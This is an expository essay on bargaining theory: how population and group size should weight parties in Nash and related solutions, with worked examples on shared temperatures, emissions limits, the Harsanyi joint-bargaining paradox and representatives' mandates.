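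The disagreement outcome was the same event for everyone in Ireland, because the existing treaties would have stayed in force. But members must also assign that event the same utility. Suppose two neighbours like it warm and one likes it cool, and one of the two who like it warm has a stove. For this neighbour, having no heating is as good as 20 degrees, so their disagreement utility is 0.4. The product is now *x*(*x* − 0.4)(1 − *x*), and the solution is about 21.8 degrees. It would be 21.3 if neither had a stove and 22 if both did, so giving one representative a weight of 2 and either neighbour's disagreement utility would produce the wrong temperature.

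The right to refuse is the hardest condition to meet. A majority of Irish voters could block the Lisbon Treaty, and after they rejected it, the other governments gave Ireland guarantees on matters such as taxation and neutrality before a second referendum approved the treaty in 2009. But no single voter could block it, and no other member state held a referendum. When only governments can refuse, the symmetric Nash product has one factor for each government, whatever its population.

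Committees can also depart from the theorem in the opposite direction. In the setting Laruelle and Valenciano studied, a winning coalition can impose an agreement on everyone else. If a majority of the five neighbours could do this, the four would choose 23 degrees. If each side sent one delegate and both had to consent, the symmetric solution would be 20.5. It is 22 only when all five can refuse.

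On the positive reading of the Nash solution, then, replication gives little reason to expect that populous countries will get more in real negotiations, because their citizens have no individual vetoes. Size could still have an effect if delegates for larger populations made more of the proposals. Anbarci and Sun summarize several models in which chance selects one party to make a proposal in each round, and a rejection may end the talks for good. As the risk of that becomes very small, the outcome approaches a weighted Nash solution in which each party's weight is its chance of being the proposer. A delegate for four neighbours would therefore have a weight of 0.8, even with only one veto, if the procedure were designed so that this delegate made four-fifths of the proposals.

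On the normative reading, an arbitrator can ask what people would agree to if each of them could refuse, even though they have no such legal right, just as the arbitrator can ask what they would agree to if they were equally skilled. The arbitrator still has to defend imagining a veto for each person rather than for each government, because Kalai's theorem shows only what follows from that choice.

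### Dividing a good and setting a common rule

The neighbours had to live with one temperature, so a warmer room for one was a warmer room for all. Now suppose the same five people divide a sum of 1, with four of them in one constituency and one in the other. The enlarged feasible set is different, because the four must share whatever their constituency receives. If they value money in proportion to the amount, the swapping argument shows that they share it equally. When the constituency receives *m*, each of its members gets *m*/4, and the product of the five gains is

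(*m*/4)⁴ × (1 − *m*) = *m*⁴(1 − *m*)/256.

Dividing by 256 does not change where the maximum lies, so *m* is 0.8, as *x* was. The weights are again 4 and 1, but all five people now get 0.2 of the money each, whereas under the common temperature four people each gained 0.8 and one gained 0.2.

The same formula therefore supports two different claims about fairness. When an agreement divides a good, a larger constituency has to spread its share over more people, and a weight proportional to population exactly offsets this. A common rule doesn't have to be shared out, so a population weight just moves it towards what most people want, at the expense of people in the smaller constituency. The argument that population weights give everyone an equal share therefore applies to dividing a fund, but not to choosing a temperature.

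Equal shares also require that people value the good in the same way. If only the four have square-root utility for money, their risk aversion again halves their effective weight. Each of them then gets one sixth of the money and the fifth person gets one third, although all five have equal weight in the formula.

### Ten thousand people and eight billion

The gap between the two cases is greatest when one constituency is tiny. If an island state of 10,000 people bargains with a representative of the other 8 billion people in the world, and weights are proportional to population, the island's weight is 1/800,001, or about 0.00000125.

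If the two representatives divide a fund of one dollar per person, and everyone values money in proportion to the amount, the island gets 10,000 dollars. That is one dollar for each islander, the same amount per person as the rest of the population gets.

If they must instead choose one worldwide limit on greenhouse gas emissions, the islanders may end up with almost nothing. Suppose the islanders want a strict limit, everyone else wants a loose one, and the frontier is straight. Each islander then gets 1/800,001 of the best possible gain in utility. This means that an islander values the agreed limit as much as a lottery with a 1 in 800,001 chance of the ideal limit and no agreement otherwise. If the sea would make the island uninhabitable without an agreement, the agreed limit is hardly better. The islanders' veto does not help them, because they prefer any gain to no agreement.

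This is also the least that the weighted solution can give them. Anbarci and Sun describe a guaranteed minimum for two parties, which is what each would expect from a lottery that makes one of them dictator, with chances equal to the weights. With population weights, the lottery is equivalent to drawing one of the 8,000,010,000 people at random and letting that person set the limit for everyone. The islanders do better on frontiers where compromise yields more, but the improvement may be small. On the quarter circle, their gain would be about 0.001.

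The islanders do well only if other people lose very little by giving them what they want. Suppose everyone else would lose a fraction *k* of their best possible gain under the islanders' ideal limit, and proportionately less under weaker limits. The islanders then get a fraction of their own best possible gain equal to their weight divided by *k*, up to 1.

| Cost to everyone else of the islanders' ideal limit | Islanders' gain as a share of their best |
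|---|---|
| 100 percent of their best gain | 0.00000125 |
| 1 percent | 0.000125 |
| 0.01 percent | 0.0125 |
| 0.001 percent | 0.125 |
| 0.0001 percent | 1 |

Whether this is a fault depends on whether small losses to many people can outweigh a large loss to a few. Under population weights they can, since a 1 percent loss for 8 billion people counts for far more than the island's survival. Someone who thinks no number of small losses can justify leaving 10,000 people close to disaster must either reject population weights for common rules or protect the islanders by limiting which rules are open to negotiation.

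### Solutions that ignore copies

Some bargaining solutions stay the same when a player is copied. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. The egalitarian solution gives all parties the same gain and makes it as large as possible, which requires a common unit of utility. If four people each have the same gain and best possible gain as party 1, both solutions impose the same condition on each of them, and repeating a condition does not change which agreements meet it.

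Suppose two parties can reach any gains for which *g*₁ + 2*g*₂ is at most 1, so party 1 can gain at most 1 and party 2 at most 0.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires *g*₁/1 = *g*₂/0.5, which gives (0.5, 0.25). The egalitarian solution requires *g*₁ = *g*₂, so each party gains a third. Under a common rule, neither solution changes when there are four copies of party 1. The Nash solution is also (0.5, 0.25) with one copy of each party, but it changes to (0.8, 0.1) with four copies of party 1.

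The results differ when party 1's four copies divide a good among themselves. Each copy's best possible gain is 1, because any one of them could in principle take all of party 1's gain, but each receives only a quarter of it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now requires (*g*₁/4)/1 = *g*₂/0.5, so *g*₁ = 0.8 and *g*₂ = 0.1. The egalitarian solution requires *g*₁/4 = *g*₂, so party 1 gets two thirds and party 2 gets one sixth.

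| Solution | One person on each side | Four against one, common rule | Four against one, divided good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.8 for each of the four, 0.1 for the other | 0.2 for each of the four, 0.1 for the other |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.5 for each of the four, 0.25 for the other | 0.2 for each of the four, 0.1 for the other |
| Egalitarian | 0.333 and 0.333 | 0.333 for everyone | 0.167 for everyone |

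Thomson examined this difference in *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986). Kalai had pointed out that the Nash solution often rewards a player who pretends to be two independent agents, and that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not. Thomson showed that the Kalai–Smorodinsky result depends on how Kalai defined replication, and that it fails if the agents can divide the player's payoff among themselves however they like. A reviewer for the mathematics database zbMATH considered this freer definition more natural, and thought Kalai's suited only a state-controlled economy because it restricts the agents' behaviour so much. But when the agreement is a common rule, such as a temperature or an emissions limit, the restriction follows from the nature of the agreement, because the agents can't divide the rule among themselves.

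Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo (2001), in *Replication invariance on NTU games*, distinguish "non-conflictual" replication, which fits copies who share a rule, from "conflictual" replication, which fits copies who compete for a good. They extend both to games in which coalitions can also act on their own.

An arbitrator who wants to prevent pretended copies from affecting a common rule therefore has a reason to use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. However, the number of real people then has no effect either, so 8 billion people count for no more than one person who shares their interests. On the straight frontier, the island of 10,000 would get half of its best possible gain against the rest of the world, and it would get the same half if it had ten inhabitants.

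### Splitting a type

Adding a copy of a party raises its total weight, but another way of turning one participant into two leaves the total unchanged. It comes from Harsanyi and Selten's work on bargaining with incomplete information, in which each party may be one of several "types". A type is a possible version of a party, with its own preferences or circumstances and a known probability.

Suppose a government bargains with a firm whose costs are low with probability 0.75 and high with probability 0.25. Only the firm knows which. Harsanyi and Selten's solution maximizes

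*g*(government) × *g*(low-cost firm)^0.75 × *g*(high-cost firm)^0.25,

where each gain is what that type expects to get, given what it knows. The exponents come from an axiom about splitting types. We could describe the low-cost firm in more detail and distinguish a low-cost firm with a blue logo, which has a probability of 0.5, from one with a red logo, which has a probability of 0.25. If the logo affects neither what the firm can do nor what it wants, the axiom requires the solution to stay the same, with both new types getting what the old one got. The formula meets this requirement because *g*^0.5 × *g*^0.25 = *g*^0.75.

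Equal exponents for all types would violate the axiom. The low-cost firm's total exponent would rise from 1 to 2 after the split, so a detail about logos would move the agreement in its favour. More generally, if a type's exponent depends only on its probability, the exponent for a probability of *r* + *s* must equal the exponent for *r* plus the exponent for *s*. If a type is split into ten equally likely parts, for example, each part must have a tenth of its exponent. Positive exponents can add up this way only if they are proportional to the probabilities.

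Harsanyi and Selten also required that if two sets of probabilities lead to the same solution on the same feasible set, any mixture of them must lead to it too. Weighting by probability satisfies this requirement too, because an agreement with the highest weighted sum of log gains under both sets of probabilities also has the highest average of the two sums.

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) applies this solution to agents so far apart in the universe that they can never affect each other. On some theories of rational choice, such agents can still benefit from giving weight to each other's values, because one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that similar agents elsewhere do the same. An agent's type consists of its values and its situation, and Treutlein assumes that agents of the same type act alike. Besides the splitting argument, he argues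 that it is fair to weight types by their prior probability, because more probable types occupy more universes in expectation.

If there are a million agents and a type has a probability of 0.03, the expected number of agents of that type is 30,000. If 30,000 of Kalai's copies represented that type at the table, and every other type were treated the same way, the solution would be the same as with the probabilities as exponents. Treutlein cautions that Harsanyi and Selten's proof covers only two players and does not apply directly to his model, and that other fairness criteria could also matter.

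Constituencies can be weighted by population as types are weighted by probability. If a country of 50 million people splits into two regions of 25 million with the same interests, weights proportional to population leave its people's total weight unchanged. If every delegate had equal weight instead, the same people would count twice as much as before, which could tempt groups to split. Weighting by population therefore satisfies a version of the splitting axiom in which a new border does not change the agreement, although the arrival of new people does.

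## How much size counts when a group bargains as one party

Under the Nash solution, people who share an interest can do worse by bargaining as a group than by bargaining separately. Suppose three people must agree on how to divide a dollar, each values money in proportion to the amount, and nobody gets anything without an agreement. The symmetric solution gives each of them a third. If two of them merge and bargain as one party, each party gets half, so the two who merged get a quarter each and the third person's share rises from a third to a half.

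John Harsanyi described this effect in a 1977 book, and economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox or the Harsanyi paradox. It arises in pure bargaining problems, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees. The two people who merge cannot produce anything without the third, so merging gives them no new threat and only reduces the number of parties. The same thing can happen when people bargain over a common rule. If the four neighbours who like it warm merge into one party against the fifth, the agreed temperature falls from 22 degrees to 20.5, and each of the four gains 0.5 instead of 0.8.

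How much the members lose depends on the weight that the merged group receives, and theorists disagree about what that weight should be.

### Equal weight for every group

Chae and Heidhues (2004), in *A group bargaining solution*, proposed a solution that accepts the paradox. In a group of *c* members, each member's gain has the exponent 1/*c*. When a pair faces one outsider, the solution therefore maximizes

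*g*₁^(1/2) × *g*₂^(1/2) × *g*₃.

The exponents within each group add to 1, so all groups have the same total weight, whatever their size. In an earlier version of the paper, Chae and Heidhues (2001) interpreted the group as an "institutional player" whose preferences aggregate those of its members. Here the aggregate is the geometric mean of the members' gains. The same formula determines how the members divide their group's share, because the division that maximizes the square root of *g*₁ × *g*₂ also maximizes *g*₁ × *g*₂. The result is a Nash solution both between groups and within them. In the dollar example, the pair get 25 cents each and the outsider gets 50.

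The distinctive axiom behind this solution applies to homogeneous groups, whose members have the same disagreement utility and can be swapped without changing the feasible set. Each member must get what they would get as the group's sole representative if every other member had to receive the same utility. If person 1 represents the pair and gains *x*, person 2 must also gain *x*, so together they use up 2*x* of the dollar. If the outsider gains *y*, then 2*x* + *y* can be at most 1. The symmetric solution maximizes *xy*, which gives *x* = 0.25 and *y* = 0.5. Providing for a second member has the same effect as changing person 1's unit of utility, which scale invariance makes irrelevant.

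Chae and Heidhues showed that only their solution satisfies this axiom together with efficiency, scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and symmetry among people who all bargain alone.

*A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) gives three other sets of axioms that lead to the same solution. All three contain scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The shortest set adds only the requirement that, when groups divide a dollar, each group gets an equal share and splits it equally among its members. In a longer set, this requirement follows from efficiency, equal treatment of interchangeable members within a group, and equal totals for all groups when they divide a dollar. Both sets assume equal totals, so neither gives an independent reason for treating groups as equals.

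The remaining set replaces equal totals with a condition on "exchangeable" groups. Two homogeneous groups are exchangeable if their members have the same disagreement utility and if, whenever one group's members can get *z* each while the other's get *w* each, the two amounts can be swapped. All members of exchangeable groups must get the same utility. This condition removes size from the problem. If one unit of utility is 25 cents for each member of the pair and 50 cents for the outsider, giving *z* units to both members of the pair costs 50*z* cents, and giving *w* units to the outsider costs 50*w* cents. The two groups are therefore exchangeable, and everyone must get the same number of units. Efficiency makes this one unit each, which is 25 cents for each member of the pair and 50 for the outsider. By scale invariance, the division stays the same in any other units.

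The symmetric Nash solution among the three individuals violates the condition on exchangeable groups, because a third of a dollar is 1.33 units for each member of the pair and only 0.67 for the outsider. Anyone who wants size to count must therefore reject both that condition and the axiom about representatives. Both compare one member of each group and ignore how many other people are in the group. This may accurately describe delegates who bargain as equals, but as a principle of fairness it assumes that size should not count, which is the point in dispute.

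Bergantiños and colleagues also proved that five solutions for more general games, in which smaller groups can achieve something on their own, all reduce to the Chae–Heidhues solution in pure bargaining. Their agreement is weak support for equal group weights, because these solutions were designed for groups that deal with each other as single agents.

### Vetoes and proposals

Bergantiños and colleagues analysed a bargaining procedure that can show where the members' loss comes from. It selects a group at random, with every group equally likely, and then randomly selects one of its members to propose an agreement. Everyone else, including the proposer's fellow members, responds in turn. If all accept, the agreement takes effect. If anyone refuses, there is a fixed probability that the procedure starts again; otherwise, the talks end in disagreement.

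With a pair and one outsider, each member of the pair has a 1 in 4 chance of making the proposal and the outsider has a 1 in 2 chance. Suppose bargaining starts again after a refusal with probability 0.9. A person who refuses can then expect 90 percent of their average share, so nobody needs to offer them more than that. When proposing, the outsider offers each member of the pair 22.5 cents and keeps 55. A member of the pair who proposes offers the other member 22.5 cents and the outsider 45, and keeps 32.5. On average, the members of the pair get 25 cents each and the outsider gets 50. Because everyone here values money in proportion to the amount, these averages are the same for any probability of starting again. In other problems, the outcome approaches the Chae–Heidhues solution as that probability approaches 1.

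The other procedure, which Juan Vidal-Puga had introduced earlier, resembles talks in which delegates first get their positions approved at home. In each group, a randomly selected member makes a proposal that all the other members must approve. One group's approved proposal is then selected at random, again with every group equally likely, and the members of the other groups vote on it. Bergantiños and colleagues showed that in pure bargaining the two procedures give everyone the same expected payoff.

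Persons 1 and 2 together make two thirds of the proposals when all three people bargain separately, but half after they merge. Every individual can block an agreement in both procedures, so the pair's loss does not come from giving up a veto. Individual vetoes are therefore not enough to make a group's size count. Kalai's replication theorem relied on them, but its copies also had equal standing in every other respect.

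### The size exponent

*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin 2004; journal version 2010) characterizes a family of solutions in which the weight of a group of *c* members is proportional to *c*^*α*. The size exponent *α* is constant within each solution and cannot be negative. Setting *α* to 0 weights groups equally, and setting it to 1 weights people equally.

If the members of a group share its weight equally, each member's gain has the exponent *c*^*α*/*c*, or *c*^(*α*−1). When *α* is 0, the exponent is 1/*c*, as in the Chae–Heidhues solution. When *α* is 1, everyone's exponent is 1, and the result is the symmetric Nash solution among individuals.

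In the dollar example, the pair has a weight of 2^*α* and the outsider has a weight of 1, so the pair together gets 2^*α*/(2^*α* + 1) of the dollar.

| Size exponent | Each member of the pair | Outsider | Effect on a group's total weight of splitting in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | multiplied by 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.41 | multiplied by 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | none |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | multiplied by 0.5 |

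The paradox occurs at every exponent below 1, while above 1 merging benefits the members at the outsider's expense. For the five neighbours, exponents of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 give temperatures of 20.5, 21.3, 22 and 22.7 degrees respectively.

Chae and Moulin derived the family from an axiom called consistency and a few properties of invariance and monotonicity. Consistency requires that if some groups take their agreed shares and leave, the others would reach the same agreement as before if they bargained again over what remains. A weighted Nash solution satisfies this axiom as long as the remaining groups keep their relative weights. Once the departing groups' gains are fixed, their factors in the product are constant, so the product of the other factors has its maximum at the same agreement. Lensberg had used the same idea, which he called stability, to characterize the symmetric Nash solution.

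The test is harder to pass if individuals can leave and the group's weight is then recalculated from its new size. Suppose that *α* is 0 and one member of the pair leaves with 25 cents. The other is now a group of one, with the same weight as the outsider, so the two would get 37.5 cents each from the remaining 75, instead of the 25 and 50 in the original agreement. If *α* is 2, the departing member takes 40 cents, and the other two would get 30 each instead of 40 and 20. Only an *α* of 1 leaves everyone's share unchanged. With any other value, consistency can hold only if groups leave as a whole or keep their original weight when members depart.

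Two assumptions, invariance and monotonicity, help to explain why the weight is a power of *c*. Invariance means that the ratio between two groups' weights depends only on the ratio between their sizes, so a group of 20 has the same advantage over a group of 10 as a pair has over one person. It then makes no difference whether an arbitrator counts people singly or in millions. Monotonicity means that a larger group never has less weight than a smaller one. If one person has a weight of 1 and a pair has a weight of 2^*α*, then by invariance a group of four must have 2^*α* times the weight of a pair, which is 4^*α*, and a group of eight must have 8^*α*.

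If a group's size is not a power of 2, its weight must fall between these values. For example, 3¹² is 531,441, which is between 2¹⁹ and 2²⁰, so the weight of a group of three, raised to the twelfth power, must be between 2^(19*α*) and 2^(20*α*). That puts the weight between about 2.997^*α* and 3.175^*α*. Higher powers of 3 narrow this range until only 3^*α* is left, and the same argument works for every other size. Since a larger group cannot have less weight, *α* cannot be negative.

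Some familiar ways of allowing for size fall outside the family. In the United States Electoral College, each state has two electors plus one for every seat it holds in the House of Representatives. A state with one seat has three electors and a state with two has four, a ratio of 1.33. For states with 20 and 40 seats, the ratio is 1.91. No single exponent produces both ratios, because the larger state is twice the size of the smaller in each pair.

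### Splitting and merging

The size exponent also determines whether a group can gain by redrawing its boundaries. Suppose a group of *c* people splits into two halves that have the same interests and bargain separately. Each half has a weight of (*c*/2)^*α*, so their total weight is

2 × (*c*/2)^*α* = 2^(1−*α*) × *c*^*α*.

Splitting a group into *k* equal parts multiplies its total weight by *k*^(1−*α*), so splitting it in half multiplies the weight by 2^(1−*α*). Any split, equal or unequal, raises the total when *α* is below 1, lowers it when *α* is above 1, and leaves it unchanged when *α* is 1. Merging has the opposite effect. With an exponent of 0.5, for instance, a group of 100 has a weight of 10, but separate groups of 70 and 30 have weights of about 8.4 and 5.5, or about 13.8 in total before rounding.

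A rule with an exponent below 1 may not survive in practice if groups can split freely. Suppose two groups of 100 people divide a dollar and the exponent is 0.5. Each group has a weight of 10 and gets 50 cents. If one group splits into 100 one-person parties, its total weight rises to 100 and it gets 91 cents. The other group's best response is to split too, after which each side gets 50 cents again, but with 200 parties bargaining instead of two.

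For any exponent below 1, a group maximizes its total weight by splitting into individuals. If every group does this, the outcome is the symmetric Nash solution among individuals. An arbitrator who chose an exponent of 0 or 0.5 to protect small groups would then get the same agreement as under an exponent of 1, after much more cumbersome talks.

When the exponent on group size is above 1, people compete to form large groups. If three people divide a dollar and the exponent is 2, two of them can merge and get 40 cents each. The third person would like to join them, but the pair has a reason to refuse, because each person in a group of three would get only about 33 cents.

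### Keeping the "right to talk"

Chae and Heidhues explained the Harsanyi paradox by saying that when bargainers merge into a group, their several "rights to talk" become one, which benefits outsiders. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, observed that it is unclear what such a right means in terms of axioms. In a bargaining procedure, however, it can mean the right to make a proposal, which members of a group could keep.

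Vidal-Puga therefore changed the procedure in which groups first approve their own proposals. It still selects one approved proposal at random, but a group's probability of selection is now proportional to its size. In a population of *n* people, a group of *c* members has a *c*/*n* chance of making the decisive proposal. Each member has a 1/*c* chance of having written the group's proposal, so every person has a 1/*n* chance of writing the decisive one, whatever the group's size. When two of the three people merge, they still have a two-thirds chance of making the decisive proposal and still get two thirds of the dollar. This removes the paradox, and the agreement is the one that a size exponent of 1 produces.

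The procedure also covers cases where smaller groups can achieve something on their own, because a group whose proposal fails may drop out while the rest continue. Vidal-Puga applied it to an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis, in which three traders can jointly obtain 5.1875. Alone, traders 1 and 2 could obtain 1 each and trader 3 could obtain 2.6875. Traders 1 and 2 together could obtain 2.5 with full information, but only 2 if each had private information, because they would lack incentives to be honest with each other.

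With full information, the pair's 2.5 and person 3's 2.6875 add up to 5.1875, so the two sides have nothing left to divide. The group weights therefore make no difference, and merging raises the expected payoff of persons 1 and 2 from 1.219 each to 1.25. With private information, cooperation between the pair and person 3 adds 0.5. Equal group weights give the pair half of this, so persons 1 and 2 get 1.125 each and do slightly worse than the 1.135 they could expect if they bargained separately. Weights by size give the pair two thirds of it, so they get 1.167 each and gain from merging.

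In the published version of the paper, Vidal-Puga (2012) showed that weighting groups by size removes the paradox in all convex games, where a person adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller one within it. One example is dividing a dollar when everyone must agree to the division.

One disadvantage of counting members is that a group can gain by adding someone who contributes nothing. Suppose persons 1 and 2 can obtain a dollar if both agree, and would normally divide it equally. Person 2 now teams up with person 3, whose help nobody needs. Vidal-Puga's procedure gives their group two thirds of the dollar, with 7/12 for person 2 and 1/12 for person 3. Person 1's share falls from a half to a third.

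Vidal-Puga defended this result with an everyday example from Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz. Someone who says "I will have to check this with my wife/husband" may get a better deal, because the other side has to convince two people. This defence is persuasive if the spouse really has to agree, but much less so if a group can add members who exist only on paper. An exponent of 1 removes the incentive to split, but a group can still gain by exaggerating its numbers, so someone has to check the count.

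### When acting together pays

The paradox also depends on what the members of a group commit to. Imai, in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, traced it to the assumption that a group must act as a single player. In an earlier model by Imai and Watanabe, people divide a dollar and can sign binding contracts to share whatever they jointly receive, but each still bargains individually. Everyone ends up in one group, and the division is the same as without contracts.

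When people differ in their attitude to risk, such a contract can even leave the members better off. In Imai's example, three people divide a dollar. Person 1 values money in proportion to the amount, while persons 2 and 3 have square-root utility. The symmetric Nash solution gives person 1 half of the dollar and the others a quarter each. If persons 2 and 3 send one representative with square-root utility, they get only a third between them, or about 17 cents each.

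Suppose instead that they sign a contract under which person 3 receives 0.6 times the square of the pair's total. Person 3's utility is the square root of this amount, so it rises in proportion to the total, and person 3 now bargains like someone who is indifferent to risk. Person 1 cannot reach an agreement without satisfying person 3. If all three people still make proposals equally often and delay costs little, the pair gets about 67 cents, of which 27 go to person 3 and 40 to person 2. Both get more than the 25 cents they would have got without the contract. The advantage comes from changing a negotiator's incentives, so it can arise even in pure bargaining.

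Merging can also give a party a better fallback. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues considered cable operators in two separate markets, each negotiating with a broadcaster over carrying its signal. A company that owns both systems can still have an agreement with one broadcaster if talks with the other fail, which can strengthen its position in both negotiations.

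Incomplete information can have a similar effect. In *Hanging Together or Hanged Separately*, Konrad and Cusack (2014) found that governments that commit to deciding by unanimity can gain bargaining power against an outsider who does not know how much each of them wants a deal. If the outsider demands too much, the most reluctant government may refuse. In *Group Bargaining*, Yoo and Sethi (2024) show other ways a group's internal rules matter in treaty ratification.

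These cases limit what we can predict about real alliances from the paradox. A group that loses bargaining weight by merging may gain more than it loses if the merger gives it a better fallback or a tougher negotiator. These advantages don't depend on how many people the group represents, so they give no reason to choose any particular size exponent.

### Groups that people cannot leave

One defence of equal group weights is that the paradox does little harm when membership is fixed. *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, an earlier version of the paper by Bergantiños and colleagues, gives the example of countries bargaining over cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Each country is a group of local governments, and no local government can leave to negotiate separately. Vidal-Puga likewise considered equal group weights suitable for tariff talks between countries,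 because the people involved do not have to decide whether they would do better alone.

Many groups do not have a fixed membership. In *Bargaining and membership*, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga studied a group whose members can each choose to stay or to bargain alone, with equal weight for every resulting party. They proved that if members change their minds one at a time, whenever it benefits them, they never return to an earlier arrangement and always settle eventually.

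In pure bargaining, counting a group as one party can cause it to break up. Suppose a group of three divides a dollar with one outsider. The outsider gets 50 cents and the three members get about 17 each. If one member leaves, there are three parties, so the leaver and the outsider get 33 cents each, and the two who stay still get 17 each. If one of them then leaves, all four people bargain separately and get 25 cents each. The first to leave drops from 33 cents to 25, but would get only 17 by going back into a group. This is again the split that an exponent of 1 would have produced without anyone leaving.

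Political groups in the European Parliament are a real example of loose membership. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga note that these groups do not usually act as single agents, because their member parties have not committed to the same policies and cooperate only when doing so benefits all of them.

A country can gain seats without changing its borders. When the United Nations was founded in 1945, the Soviet Union obtained separate seats for two of its republics, Ukraine and Belarus. The General Assembly votes rather than applying a Nash solution, but there is the same incentive to obtain more seats wherever each seat counts equally. The defence therefore requires fixed rules about who may send a delegate, as well as fixed borders.

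If both are fixed, nobody can exploit equal group weights by splitting, but this answers only the objection about incentives. People in a large group may also object that they get less than people in a small one, and their objection is stronger if they can't leave. In the last example, a member who can't leave must accept 17 cents while the outsider gets 50, instead of leaving to get 33.

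## What a representative should maximize when members disagree

Members of most constituencies disagree with one another, as Irish voters did over the Lisbon Treaty. Their representative needs a mandate, a rule that combines members' gains into the single gain used in the bargaining formula. The choice of mandate can change the agreement as much as the choice of weight can.

If every person should count equally, each representative should maximize the geometric mean of its members' gains, which for three members is the cube root of the product of their gains. Bargaining between the representatives, with weights proportional to population, then leads to the same agreement as bargaining among all the individuals.

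### The geometric mean and the individual bargain

Suppose constituency *k* has *c*ₖ members, and let *G*ₖ be the geometric mean of their gains. Raising *G*ₖ to the power *c*ₖ undoes the root and gives the product of the members' gains. For *m* constituencies, therefore,

product of all individuals' gains = *G*₁^*c*₁ × *G*₂^*c*₂ × … × *G*ₘ^*c*ₘ.

The symmetric Nash solution among all the individuals maximizes the left side, and the weighted Nash solution among the representatives, with populations as weights, maximizes the right side. The two sides are equal for every agreement, so the same agreement maximizes both. Kalai's replication theorem covers the special case in which all members of a constituency have the same gain.

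No essentially different mandate has this property. Suppose a representative were indifferent between agreements A and B even though the product of its members' gains was higher under A. If people elsewhere gained very slightly more under B, the representatives would choose B and the individuals would choose A. The mandate must therefore depend only on the geometric mean. If it must also double whenever every member's gain doubles, it must be a constant multiple of the geometric mean, which leads to the same agreement.

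Taking the root also matters. A representative that maximized the product of its members' gains without the root would rank agreements in the same order, but weighting by population would then count the members twice, so the group's effective weight would grow with the square of its size instead of in proportion to it.

A representative's mandate and a group's weight are separate choices. An arbitrator who wants equal weights for all groups can still ask each representative to maximize a geometric mean, as in the solution of Chae and Heidhues.

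When an option is a lottery, the representative should work out each member's expected gain before taking the geometric mean. Suppose a coin toss decides whether two members gain 9 and 1 or 1 and 9. The geometric mean is 3 either way, but each member's expected gain is 5. Members who bargained for themselves would treat the lottery as a gain of 5 each, so their representative should value it at 5.

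Members may also disagree about how likely an outcome is. Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that when two players build a machine to act for both of them, an efficient policy must judge each player's gain by that player's own beliefs. Suppose that tomorrow Ann and Ben will share one unit of a good. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 80 percent and Ben thinks it is 20 percent. An equal split gives each of them 0.5. If Ann gets everything when it rains and Ben gets everything when it doesn't, each expects 0.8. A representative who applied a single forecast of 50 percent to both would see no advantage in this arrangement.

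### Why an average gives a different result

A representative might more naturally maximize its members' average gain. Suppose a group of three bargains with one outsider over two options, X and Y.

| | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of the three members | 9, 9, 1 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Outsider's gain | 4 | 4 |
| Product of the four individual gains | 324 | 500 |
| Members' average gain | 6.33 | 5 |
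| Weighted product, using the average | 1,016 | 500 |
| Members' geometric mean gain | 4.33 | 5 |
| Weighted product, using the geometric mean | 324 | 500 |

Four individuals bargaining for themselves would choose Y. If the group has a weight of 3 and its representative maximizes the members' average gain, the outcome is X instead, although the outsider is indifferent between the two. The average exceeds the geometric mean unless all members gain the same amount, so averaging overrates agreements that treat members unequally.

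Averaging also depends on the relative scale of the members' utilities. If the third member's utility were measured in units a tenth as large, their gain would be 10 under X and 50 under Y. The average would be 9.33 under X and 20 under Y, so the representative would switch to Y even though nobody's preferences had changed. The geometric mean would rise by the same factor, about 2.15, under both options, so it would still favour Y.

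Someone who can compare the members' utilities may object that X is better because it produces a larger total gain, which the geometric mean doesn't measure. This is reasonable as an objection to the Nash solution as a whole. It is harder to justify adding utilities within a constituency but not between constituencies. One could argue that fellow citizens share courts and a tax system that already compare their interests, but then the agreement would no longer be the one individuals would reach by bargaining for themselves.

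Using the average causes no problem if members can freely compensate each other. If the gains in the example are money that members can share, X gives the group 19 to divide, or 6.33 each, and every member does better than under Y. *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad 2008) treats each country as identical to its median voter and notes that differences within countries would not matter anyway, because the model allows side payments. A mandate can rely on this argument only if the winners actually pay the losers.

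### Minorities inside a large constituency

Suppose two countries are negotiating how strict to make a common rule. People who want it strict gain *x*, people who want it lax gain 1 − *x*, and no one gains anything without an agreement. Country A has 100 million inhabitants, of whom 60 million want a strict rule and 40 million want a lax one. All 50 million inhabitants of country B want a lax rule. In a bargain among individuals, 60 million people want a strict rule and 90 million want a lax one, so *x* is 0.4.

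| Mandate of A's representative | Weight of A | Gain of people who want a strict rule | Gain of people who want a lax rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of all members | 100 million | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average of all members | 100 million | 0 | 1 |
| A's majority only | 100 million | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A's majority only | 60 million | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Under a majority mandate, the 40 million people who want a lax rule add to the weight of the side they oppose, so they would do better if the census left them out. An arbitrator who weights countries by population should therefore ask whose gains each representative takes into account. Giving A a weight of only 60 million, to match the majority its representative serves, removes part of the distortion, but the other 40 million still have no influence.

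Maximizing the average can sacrifice a majority just as easily. A's average gain is 0.4 + 0.2*x*, which hardly changes with *x* because the two camps' opposing interests nearly cancel out. A's representative therefore has little reason to resist B, and the solution gives 60 million people nothing.

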